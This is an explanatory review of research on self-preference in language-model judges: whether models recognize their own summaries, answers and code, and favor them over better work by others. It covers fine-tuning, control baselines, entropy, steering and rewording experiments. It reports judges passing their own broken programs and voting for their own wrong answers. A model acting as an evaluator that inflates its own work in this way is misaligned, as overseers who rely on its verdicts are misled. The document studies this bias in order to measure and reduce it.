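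After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was much better at telling its own summaries from GPT-4's, but it still rated the two about equally. If recognizing a summary as its own were enough to make GPT-3.5 favor it, the preference score should have risen as well. The score did rise in comparisons with human summaries, but much less than recognition did.

After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5's recognition score against human summaries rose from 0.581 to 0.778, and its preference score rose slightly more, from 0.528 to 0.753. Against GPT-4, both scores stayed close to 0.5. Carryover between two questions that both ask for a "1" or a "2" can't easily explain a change in ratings, so the XSUM result is some of the better evidence for the hypothesis. But since recognition and preference diverged on CNN, the linear relationship seen in the pairwise tests doesn't hold in general.

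### An ability, or a reason for each choice

Panickssery and colleagues limit their main claim to a model's general ability to recognize its own summaries. They leave open whether recognizing a particular summary leads the model to favor it. Fine-tuning changes the model as a whole, so researchers can use it to test the claim about ability but not to show why the model chose one summary over another.

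The researchers checked whether a model's recognition of its own summaries and its preference for them went together on individual pairs. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, tau was 0.41 before fine-tuning. This means that, for two articles chosen at random and leaving ties aside, GPT-3.5 had about a 70% chance of more strongly preferring its own summary of the article where it was more confident that it had written the summary. After fine-tuning on XSUM, tau was 0.74, which corresponds to 87%. Llama 2's tau on XSUM fell from 0.73 to 0.58 after the same training.

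The item-level claim predicts a positive correlation on single pairs, but clear writing could also produce one. If GPT-3.5 tends both to prefer clear summaries and to identify them as its own, its answers will agree even if recognition doesn't cause the preference.

GPT-4's answers suggest that recognition didn't cause all of its preferences for its own summaries. On CNN articles, it preferred its own summary in both orders in 87.7% of pairs, but identified it in both orders in 59.5%. So in at least 28% of pairs, it consistently preferred its own summary without consistently identifying it. Weak recognition may have influenced those choices, or GPT-4's summary may have been better. To test directly whether recognizing a particular summary makes a model favor it, Panickssery and colleagues suggested rewording summaries so that models no longer recognize them. *Mitigating Self-Preference by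 Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) later took up this approach.

### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

It's hard to say how much self-preference is justified with summaries, because people disagree about which summary is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using questions with checkable answers. In it, 11 models answered mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks, then judged their own answers against those of seven other models.

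The models that solved more problems also favored their own answers more, with correlations of about 0.8 on each kind of task. Most of this preference was justified. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest judges, was right about 97% of the time when it favored its own answer to a mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was correct.

When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still favored its own in 86% of cases. The two percentages are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a judge is right and its rival wrong on 95 problems, and the reverse is true on 5. If the judge votes for itself on 93 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5, then 93 of its 97 votes for itself are justified, or 96%. But it also voted for itself in 4 of the 5 cases where it was wrong, or 80%. A strong model makes few mistakes, so even if it usually favors its own wrong answers,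 few of its votes for itself are unjustified.

Chen and colleagues found that this unjustified preference tended to be greater in stronger models but was smaller when the judge reasoned step by step before voting. For Qwen2.5 7B, for example, it fell from 57% to 19% on the mathematics problems.

Even when a model's vote for its own answer is unjustified, the model may not be favoring itself. If it makes the same algebra mistake every time on a certain problem, it will write the wrong answer and later mark that answer as correct. It would also mark the answer as correct if it came from another model that had made the same mistake.

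### Swapping in another model's poor answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed their control-group baseline to separate these cases. It replaces the judge's poor answer with a substitute, another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's. The measure of self-preference is

difference = s(own answer, rival's answer) − s(substitute, rival's answer),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. They averaged the difference over all the questions that qualified. If several models had given suitable poor answers, they used the average support for those substitutes.

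Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 70% chance of winning against the rival's correct one. It gives two other models' wrong answers 55% and 45%, for an average of 50%, so the difference is 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. On a second question, the judge gives its own wrong answer 40% and another model's wrong answer 45%, a difference of −5 points. Over the two questions, the difference averages 7.5 points. Only that much of the judge's 55% average support for its own wrong answers is specific to its own answers, so the 55% alone would make the bias look more serious than it is.

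Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, including those by Panickssery and Chen, using 16 models and nine sets of tasks. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. They attribute that share to judges' uncertainty about questions they had answered badly. They also found that a judge's votes were about as evenly split when it assessed its own poor answers as when it assessed substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85.

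Uncertainty may not explain all of the 89.6%. The baseline also removes votes by a judge that is confidently wrong when the substitute contains the same mistake. Subtracting both kinds of vote is correct, because in neither case is the judge responding to its own authorship.

### The same summaries with the baseline

On news summaries, the self-preference disappeared completely. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse, then gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 their own inferior summaries and other models' inferior summaries to judge:

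| | Support for own inferior summary | Difference from substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0% | −19.8 points |

GPT-4 gave its own inferior CNN summaries a 49% chance of winning and the substitutes 67%. Both models probably favored the substitutes because they were better than the summaries they replaced, not because the models were biased against themselves. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each substitute only had to lose to the same rival as GPT-4's summary, and it could lose narrowly where GPT-4's lost badly. Two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are at least both wrong, but two summaries that are worse than the same rival can differ widely in quality.

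The negative numbers therefore don't show that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are biased against their own writing, and a poor match could even hide a small self-preference. The numbers still undermine the original case for self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 favored its own summaries more than human opinion seemed to justify, but they hadn't tested whether it would favor another model's equally good summaries as much.

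### Where some self-preference remains

On other tasks, some judges still favored their own poor answers after the subtraction. This table counts the judges whose remaining self-preference was statistically significant and gives the largest such remainder for each task:

| Task | Judges with a significant remainder | Largest remainder |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 7 of 11 | Llama 3.3 70B: 23.3 points, from 65.4% |
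| Mathematics | 2 of 11 | Qwen2.5 72B: 20.0 points, from 54.1% |
| Programming | 7 of 11 | Qwen2.5 72B: 10.3 points, from 25.8% |
| Open-ended instructions | 5 of 8 | Gemma 2 9B: 22.9 points, from 43.5% |
| Truthfulness | 3 of 3 | Gemma 2 9B: 12.3 points, from 28.9% |
| Translation | 3 of 3 | Gemma 2 9B: 8.1 points, from 23.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 1 of 3 | Llama 4 Scout: 6.5 points, from 35.3% |

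Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. On general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B kept 19.3 of its original 62.0 percentage points, while the smallest Qwen judge kept 2.8. The mathematics results are the least certain, because Qwen2.5 72B made so few mistakes that its figure is based on 20 examples.

Reasoning before voting looked less helpful when self-preference was measured against the baseline than it did in Chen's original results. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B showed no self-preference beyond the baseline when it voted immediately, but 18.4 points when it reasoned first. On general knowledge, reasoning eliminated self-preference beyond the baseline for Qwen2.5 7B and slightly reduced it for Qwen2.5 14B. A judge that reasons may work through the problem again, make the same mistake and become more confident in its own answer.

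The baseline shows that a judge treats its own poor answers differently from other models' poor answers, but not why. The judge might recognize its own answer, or it might be persuaded by an explanation in a familiar style. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have given models a preference for certain ways of persuading, which would also appear in their explanations of general-knowledge answers. They didn't test whether the judges with the largest remainders were also the best at recognizing their own answers.

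Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer judges. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failed work by how often it passed failed work from unrelated models. On programming tasks, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. On simple formatting rules, such as a ban on commas, only two of twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

GPT-5's ratio is striking, but it may not be mostly due to the code being its own. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the programming tests correctly, so it rarely passed bad code from any model, and dividing by a low rate for other models makes the ratio large. Its own failures may also be harder to spot, since code by a strong model is more likely to fail on an unusual case than to be obviously broken. Roytburg's method handles this better because it compares failures on the same question, though two wrong programs for the same task can still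 differ in how obvious their faults are.

Unlike Roytburg's team, which varied the answers shown to the same judge, the medical study by Ansari and colleagues had different judges assess the same answer. Even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest favored their own, so superior quality can't explain the gap. The gap remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. In simulated consultations with patients, it was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. The study included 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the favoring isn't limited to the older models in the summary experiments. But a model that writes in the style it prefers would show the same gap even if it didn't recognize its own answers.

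Roytburg and colleagues tested only judges that had not been trained to recognize their own summaries. Their results call into question the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues found before training, but don't directly explain why it rose after GPT-3.5 learned to recognize its summaries. A judge may have no special preference for its own summaries at first and acquire one through training.

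Researchers could find out by giving GPT-3.5 the same substitutes before and after recognition training. If the trained model supported its own inferior summaries much more than those of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that supplied its substitutes, training would have created a preference for its own text in particular. If its support for both rose equally, it would have learned to prefer a kind of summary that other models also write.

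## Recognition that shows in a model's predictions but not in its answers

Most models used as judges have not had the recognition training that GPT-3.5 received. If their self-preference depends on recognizing their own text, they must be able to recognize it without that training, and researchers disagree about whether they can.

### Asking models directly

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts and answered yes or no when asked if it had written each one. In a separate task, it picked the author from a list of the ten models.

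Because each model had written only a tenth of the texts, a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and the best only matched 90%. When they had to pick the author, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text. On the long texts, 97.7% of answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

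The yes-or-no results partly measure how cautious a model is about claiming authorship. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and it explained one "no" by writing that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea." GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts it read. A cautious model might assign a slightly higher probability of authorship to its own texts than to others and still answer no every time.

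Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, used a measure that can detect recognition even when a model's answers don't show it. They compared the probability that Llama 3 8B gave to "yes" after its own text with the probability it gave after a human's text. If "yes" gets 20% after the model's own text and 10% after the human's, the model has told them apart, even though it would answer "no" both times.

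By this measure, the chat version of Llama was right 66% of the time when the texts were continuations of a passage. On two sets of news summaries it scored 61% and 57%, and on a set of tasks based on Wikipedia articles it did no better than chance. The base version, which hadn't gone through post-training, stayed close to 50% on all four.

Llama may have been recognizing the way chat assistants write, though, rather than its own writing in particular. When it saw texts in pairs, it could distinguish its own from both human texts and those of other chat models, but its texts were often longer. Once the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, Llama mostly lost the ability to distinguish its own from other chat models' texts, while it could still distinguish them from human texts.

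### Claiming the better text

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found that models tend to claim the better-looking text as their own, a tendency called the quality heuristic. They modeled their test on banks' security questions. Each of ten models wrote questions whose answers should help it tell its own replies from those of other models. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

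Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so GPT-3.5's choices depended on some difference between the answers, but it usually picked the wrong one. In general, weaker and stronger models alike picked the stronger model's answer as their own. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

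Some answers contained more obvious clues. For example, Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user. It picked out its own answers 80% of the time when they had this kind of opening, compared with 67% when they had neither that nor a refusal. A model could learn about such habits without learning much else about its own style.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the quality heuristic comes from post-training, in which developers reward models for answers that people rate highly. A model trained to produce the best available answer may treat any very good answer as one it could have written. Different companies' models would also tend to agree about which answer is best, because the people who rate their answers have similar tastes. This is a conjecture, but it fits Bai's experiment, where models attributed much of the text to GPT and Claude. Their written reasoning often associated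 good writing with those two families.

St. Amand and colleagues measured how much the heuristic matters in 21 newer models that had not been specially trained to recognize their own text. They measured each model's strength by its Elo rating on Arena, a website that rates models based on people's votes between their answers. In the pairwise format, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points that the judge was rated above the other model. The average judge scored about 60% against a model with the same rating. By this estimate, it would identify its own text 90% of the time against a model rated 200 points lower, and 30% of the time against one rated 200 points higher.

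Stronger models had seemed much better at recognizing themselves, with correlations between strength and self-recognition of 0.58 to 0.80 for different kinds of text. Among pairs of models within 20 points of each other, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. There were few such pairs, but the drop suggests that strong models did well mostly because their text was better than the alternatives.

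The researchers also asked the same models which text was higher quality, changing little else in the prompt. When the models compared two texts, their scores on one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in their scores on the other, depending on the kind of text. When they saw one text at a time, it was 4% to 75%. Even the strong correlation for pairs doesn't show which judgment influences the other.

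Some models did well even against equally rated models, with an estimated accuracy of 78% for Qwen 3 80B and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But equal ratings mean only that people like the two models about equally, and the judge may have different preferences. If Qwen prefers its own writing style, it could score well above chance by claiming whichever text it prefers.

### Measuring uncertainty instead of asking

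The quality heuristic can influence any answer about authorship, so it helps to have a measure that doesn't rely on asking. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked at how certain a model is about the next word as it reads. The usual measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each possible next word and the sum covers all of them. Suppose only two words are possible. If each has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Low entropy means that the model has nearly made up its mind. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on how well the model predicted the words that actually came.

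Llama 3.1 70B's median entropy was 0.02 when it read its own chat answers and 1.74 when it read ordinary web pages. An entropy of 1.74 is about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely words. But web pages differ from chat answers in many ways, so the researchers also had Llama read answers that it and four other chat models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers than on the others. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference when it read the same texts.

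To check whether Llama's answers were easier to predict than the others, the researchers had all five models read one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text, which wouldn't happen if one model's text were easiest for all of them.

The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was between 0.1 and 0.4 in models with about 70 billion. To find out when in training the gap appears, the researchers compared versions of OLMo 3 32B from successive stages. The base version had no gap. After the model learned to imitate example answers, a gap appeared, but only when the text was placed where the assistant's own words normally go. After the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the gap appeared wherever the text was placed.

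Neither stage trained the model on answers it was producing at the time. This is surprising if, as Ackerman and Panickssery think, chat models recognize their own writing because post-training gave them experience of it. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's words might make a model more confident whenever it reads such words, and that this confidence then builds on itself.

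Part of the explanation seems to lie in surprise. The surprise of a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given it, so a word with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69. The researchers added one word to a text, choosing a more or less likely word each time, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b.

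H is the entropy before the word, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the word's surprise. When a model writes by drawing words from its own predictions, S equals H on average, so S − H measures how much more surprising the word was than expected. The model became less certain about what came next after a surprising word and more certain after an unsurprising one. The slope a was similar in the base and chat models. On web text b was close to zero, but in the chat format it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when the word was exactly as surprising as expected.

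When the researchers changed the internal activity that tracks surprise, the entropy of the model's predictions changed too, which is evidence that surprise directly affects certainty. A model's own text should rarely surprise it, so its predictions should become steadily more confident as it reads that text.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. The name is reasonable in that the model treats its own text differently from similar text by others, and the measure doesn't involve judging quality. But much of the effect could occur because the text keeps matching the model's predictions, without the model representing the text as its own. G. and Lindsey leave open how the model distinguishes its text from other text.

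### How a model reports that it didn't write something

The same study also used prefills to test models' statements about authorship. A prefill is text that an experimenter places at the start of a model's answer as if the model had written it. For example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then put "Haggis is" at the start of its answer.

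The chat model tends to settle on a topic before it writes its first word. When the prefill introduced a different topic, the model's entropy was higher for the rest of the answer than when the same prefill followed a question about haggis. This happened with all eight subjects the researchers tried, from foods to philosophers.

The researchers then told the model to finish its answer and report whether someone else had supplied the beginning. In the five subjects where short prefills were reliably detectable, its probability of reporting a prefill was between 56% and 99%. A model stores internal results for each word it reads and uses them as it writes. To find out how the model detected the prefills, the researchers replaced the stored results for the question about any food with those for a question about haggis, so that the prefill now matched the topic the model had apparently been about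 to discuss. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

The reverse change made the model report that text it had written was a prefill. After the model freely chose a food, the researchers altered the record so that it seemed to have planned to discuss haggis. This could produce the false report in all eight subjects.

These changes worked even when the researchers made them after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the text with its earlier intention only when it has to report on it. When the researchers separated the part of the change that involved surprise and entropy from the rest, that part had no effect on the report and the rest had the full effect. So the report relied on a different mechanism from the one that makes the model more confident as it reads unsurprising text.

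Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. When he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's answer, Claude later said the word was an accident. But if he first added the internal pattern for "bread" to Claude's activity from before the answer, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Whether Claude claimed the word as its own depended on what its earlier activity appeared to contain, though Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

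By contrast, a judge that reads a summary it wrote in an earlier conversation has no stored intention to compare it with, so it must rely on the text. The prefill experiments show that one kind of report about authorship is separate from the entropy effect, but a judge asked whether a summary is in its style may use a different mechanism from either.

### Differences that don't reach the answer

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, looked for recognition in a model's internal activity when it reads a single text and has to say whether it wrote it. They recorded the final layer's activity after the model read its own texts and after it read another writer's, then found the patterns most typical of each group. They attributed a new text to the writer whose patterns better matched the activity it produced. Finally, they edited that activity so that the model would give the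 corresponding answer.

| Model | Average accuracy when asked | Average accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 48.8% | 88.0% |

The models answered no better than chance, but their internal activity contained enough information to do much better. Qwen's accuracy at telling its own text from human text rose from 46% to 99.5%. Zhou and colleagues argue that models have a hidden awareness of what is theirs, which they lose when they reduce their internal activity to a single word.

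A simpler reading is that any attentive reader responds differently to different writers. The researchers labeled the example texts themselves and used those labels to find the relevant patterns. Qwen's activity also differed between human texts and ChatGPT's, neither of which was its own. A model might represent many differences in style without representing any of the styles as its own.

One result fits the idea of hidden awareness somewhat better. When the researchers asked Qwen about authorship, its activity separated its own texts from other texts more clearly, but separated human texts from ChatGPT's less clearly. Asking about authorship may therefore make the model attend to whether the text is its own. But the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the activity, which can distort the distances between groups.

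### Is it recognition or only familiarity?

Wataoka and colleagues found that models prefer low-perplexity text. This preference could explain why models favor their own text even without recognizing it. If familiarity also guided what models say about authorship, it would be hard to tell whether recognition or familiarity explains self-preference.

Llama 3 8B apparently makes little use of perplexity when judging whether it wrote a text. When the texts were continuations of a passage, Llama's own version had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs, so the model could have been right almost every time by picking the text it found more predictable. But the correlation between its authorship answers and perplexity was close to zero in these pairs, and never higher than 0.16 in any comparison that Ackerman and Panickssery made.

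G. and Lindsey think their two mechanisms could explain why perplexity predicts models' preferences but not their claims of authorship. A judge's preference might depend on how well it predicts a text, while its answer about authorship depends on something else. The judge could then favor its own text without being able to report having written it.

Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity and recognition against each other in nine judges. They again compared judges' leniency toward their own failed work with their leniency toward unrelated models' failed work, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They calculated the ratio for the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, and then separately for the judge's own outputs that it did and didn't identify as its own:

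| Task | Most predictable quarter | Identified as own | Not identified as own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Formatting rules | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Familiarity doesn't seem to explain all self-preference on programming. If it did, the ratio should be close to 1 among equally familiar outputs, but it was 1.48. The test is fairly coarse, because a judge's own programs might still be more predictable than the others within the same quarter. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be useful.

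Recognition made a much clearer difference on programming. When judges identified their own broken programs as theirs, they were almost twice as likely to pass them as other models' broken programs, but when they didn't, they were less likely to. On the formatting rules, the difference was too small to be clear. The programming result is some of the best evidence for the item-level claim in judges without recognition training, because it links leniency to the particular programs that a judge identified as its own.

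The quality heuristic could produce the same result without recognition, though. A judge that overlooks the fault in one of its own programs will pass the program and may also claim it as its own, because it looks good. If the judge notices the fault, it will fail the program and may decide that someone else wrote it. Length could also contribute. Across a larger group of twelve judges, the self-preference ratio on programming was 5.32 for the longest quarter of the judges' own outputs and 0.90 for the shortest.

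Researchers could test this by looking at broken programs that a judge claims as its own but another model wrote. If the judge is as lenient toward these as toward its own broken programs, its leniency depends on either which programs it believes it wrote or which it believes are good. If it is lenient only toward programs it did write, neither belief would be enough to explain the result.

### Changing a claim of authorship from inside

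Researchers can also use activation steering to change a model's answers about authorship without altering the text. This method adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. To find a pattern for authorship, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that Llama 3 8B had attributed correctly and subtracted the model's average activity for human texts from its average activity for its own texts. They also removed anything related to the words in its answers, such as "yes" or "me."

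At the most effective settings, adding the pattern made Llama claim it had written every text, and subtracting the pattern made it deny writing any. When asked who had written a news report on election lawsuits, Llama normally guessed a journalist, but with the pattern added it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the pattern from Llama's activity reduced its claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%. Its answers to unrelated questions didn't change, so the pattern wasn't just a general tendency to agree.

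The researchers then added the pattern only while Llama was reading a text, not while it was answering. Llama became more likely to claim that text as its own, and when shown two texts, it could be led to switch its claim from one to the other. The pattern therefore affects how Llama interprets what it reads as well as how it answers.

It is less clear what the pattern represents. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. Post-training encourages many chat models to write in a cheerful, conversational style, which may be why Llama had trouble telling its texts from theirs. People also tend to rate such text highly, so a pattern for recognizing the model's own style could overlap with one for how good a text sounds.

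To connect this with self-favoring, an experimenter would have to steer a judge's belief about authorship and see whether its ratings changed. Ackerman and Panickssery measured only what Llama said about authorship. Roytburg and colleagues used steering to suppress self-preference itself in *Breaking the Mirror*, a 2025 paper that Pombal and colleagues mention. But reducing self-preference this way doesn't show that recognition caused it, because the suppressed activity might represent style or quality. The researchers would also need to check whether the judge became less likely to claim its own text.

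### How this compares with the letters of a name

The entropy results resemble the preference that Nuttin found for the letters of people's own names. In both cases, the response changes when the material is connected to the person or model, even though nobody has pointed out the connection. The response also depends on a history that others don't share, such as a person's years of writing their name or the training that shaped which words a chat model expects.

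However, Jef can easily say whether J is in his name. He overlooks the connection only because he isn't thinking about it while he chooses. Many models can't reliably identify their own text even when someone asks them directly, so inattention doesn't fully explain their failure. In this respect they are more like the German women who graded their own disguised accents generously but mostly didn't recognize their voices. Those women may have favored an accent they found easy to follow, much as a model acting as a judge may favor text that fits its predictions.

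Familiarity also seems to explain less of the letter preference than of the entropy gap. People's good feelings about themselves seem to extend to the letters, but the entropy experiments show no sign of a similar effect in models.

The most important difference is that circling a letter expresses a preference, while low entropy only reflects confidence about the next word. A model can be confident about how a dull sentence will end without rating it highly. G. and Lindsey didn't ask their models to rate the texts, so we can't tell from their results whether the models that reacted most strongly to their own writing also favored it most.

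## Rewording a model's text so that it is harder to recognize

Training a judge to recognize its own writing may also change the judge in other ways. Rewording the text avoids this problem because it leaves the judge unchanged. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng altered models' answers so that the models would have more trouble recognizing their own, then checked whether the models favored those answers less. Because they altered individual answers, their experiments bear on the item-level claim.

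### A reading test with known answers

Mahbub and Feng used 2,086 multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging about 4,200 words. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose one of four options and gave a short reason. Each model then read the passage, the question, its own answer and a rival's, and judged which answer was correct. The instructions didn't say who had written the answers.

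The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one model had chosen the right option, and they dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the two answers. They focused on what they call harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

The three larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply in the harmful cases. DeepSeek-V3 beat other models 73% of the time by its own verdicts, but the true figure was 66%. The two smaller models underrated themselves and often chose another model's answer when their own was right.

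The researchers also asked each judge, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, the correlation between claiming an answer and voting for it was 0.63. If judges had picked their own answer half the time on each question, this correlation would mean they chose the same answer both times in about four out of five cases.

The connection is close, but the quality heuristic could also produce it. A judge that mistakes the wrong option for the right one will rate its own answer as better, so it may claim to have written that answer for the same reason it votes for it.

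### Replacing two words

Some programs for detecting machine-written text make small changes to the text and measure how much its perplexity changes for a particular model. A large change suggests that the model wrote the text. Mahbub and Feng guessed that recognition might be just as sensitive to small changes. They had an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, choose two words in the judge's explanation and replace them with synonyms, avoiding very common words and any that appeared in the question. They left the rival's answer unchanged.

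After the edits, the judges recognized their own answers less often, especially the stronger judges, and they voted less often for their own wrong answers. Four further judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Recognized its own answer, before and after | Chose the rival's correct answer in harmful cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
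| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

Both measures moved in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But the edits reduced recognition by only one to three percentage points, so they can't show what would happen if a judge couldn't recognize its own answers at all. Most of the favoring also remained. Kimi K2, for example, still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

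Mistral's results are hard to reconcile with the item-level claim. It identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet before the edits it voted for its own answer in 73% of the harmful cases. Its votes also changed the most, although its recognition score barely moved. Its low score may partly reflect answers that changed with the order of the texts, and a model can react to its own writing without being able to report it. Still, Mistral didn't favor its own answers because of a belief that it could state when asked.

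### Checking that the edits didn't lower the quality

A judge might also rate an edited answer lower because the new words fit badly. To test this, Mahbub and Feng had each judge assess other models' edited answers. If the edits only made answers worse, an edited answer should have lost about as much support from other judges as from the model that wrote it. All the judges reacted more strongly to edits of their own answers.

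The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their edited versions, without knowing which was which. Five people judged each pair, and the 2,500 judgments showed no detectable preference for either version. Judgments from OpenAI's o3 model, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human judges, also showed little difference in quality.

These checks make a general loss of quality an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out familiarity. If the detection programs work as intended, replacing a word makes a text less predictable mainly to the model that wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer text they find predictable. The edits could therefore reduce an answer's support from its author more than from other judges, even if the author never recognized the answer as its own.

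Mahbub and Feng also made the same edits where the judge's own answer was right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points, which means the edits removed more of its correct votes for itself than its incorrect ones. The edits evidently weakened its support for its own answers whether or not those answers were right.

### When both answers are in the judge's own words

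If small changes in wording reduce self-preference, removing all differences in style should reduce it further. Mahbub and Feng therefore had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the judge to have more trouble telling which answer was its own.

The opposite happened. Judges became better at identifying their original answer and voted for it more often when it was wrong.

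Suppose the judge and its rival were asked why a ship's captain turned back. The judge wrongly answered that she feared a storm, and the rival correctly answered that she was short of fuel. After the paraphrase, both answers sound like the judge, but one still mentions a storm and the other fuel. If the judge still considers the storm explanation correct, it can vote for that answer on those grounds. It can also infer that it wrote the answer, because it would have given the same explanation.

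Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief". They conclude that recognition and favoring can both depend on style or on content, and that content becomes the main factor once the style is the same. In their view, nobody can eliminate self-preference, because a judge would have to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct. They suggest trying instead to stop judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

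Shared belief explains why the judge could still identify its answer, but it doesn't explain as clearly why the judge's preference for that answer grew. The rival's original wording may have made the correct answer more convincing, for example by quoting a telling detail that the paraphrase left out. A judge that disagrees with an answer may also restate it less persuasively. The human raters compared only the synonym edits, so their ratings don't show whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals.

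Recognition and self-preference both fell after the synonym edits and both rose after the paraphrasing. This fits the hypothesis that one causes the other, but it also fits a simpler account in which the judge answers both questions by choosing the option it agrees with.

### Setting style against belief

In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng had the judge explain the rival's correct option and the rival explain the judge's wrong one, so that the explanation in the judge's style supported an answer the judge did not believe. In the ship example, the judge would read its own argument for fuel and the rival's argument for the storm.

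The two smaller models kept their original wrong option more often when the rival argued for it. The three larger models instead chose the correct option more often when it came with their own explanation, though they still kept their original choice in most cases. Mahbub and Feng take the larger models' shift as evidence that these models recognize and favor their own writing, even when it contradicts their earlier answer.

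The quality of the arguments could explain both results. A large model probably argues better than most of its rivals, so the correct option becomes more convincing when the large model defends it. A small model probably argues worse than its rivals, so its wrong option becomes more convincing when a rival defends it. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they didn't control for persuasiveness or length. Showing the same swapped explanations to an outside judge would help test this explanation, because better arguments should sway that judge too. The experiment in which people received their own arguments under another name had a similar problem, because the swap also changed which conclusion they thought was theirs.

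### Restyling computer code

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether changing a program's style reduces self-preference. The judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, compared their own faulty programs with working programs by six other models. An outside model rewrote the judges' programs in a different style, for example by replacing step-by-step instructions with a more compact expression, but kept the comments. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites that gave different results on the test cases.

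After the rewriting, Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate against three of the six rivals and stayed the same against the others. Llama 3.3 70B improved against five. Recognition mostly fell too, but accuracy sometimes rose without a fall in recognition. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own programs against GPT-3.5's, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition score went from 13.6% to 14.3%. Against Llama 3.2 1B, its accuracy rose from 67% to 83%, though it recognized none of its own programs before or after the rewriting.

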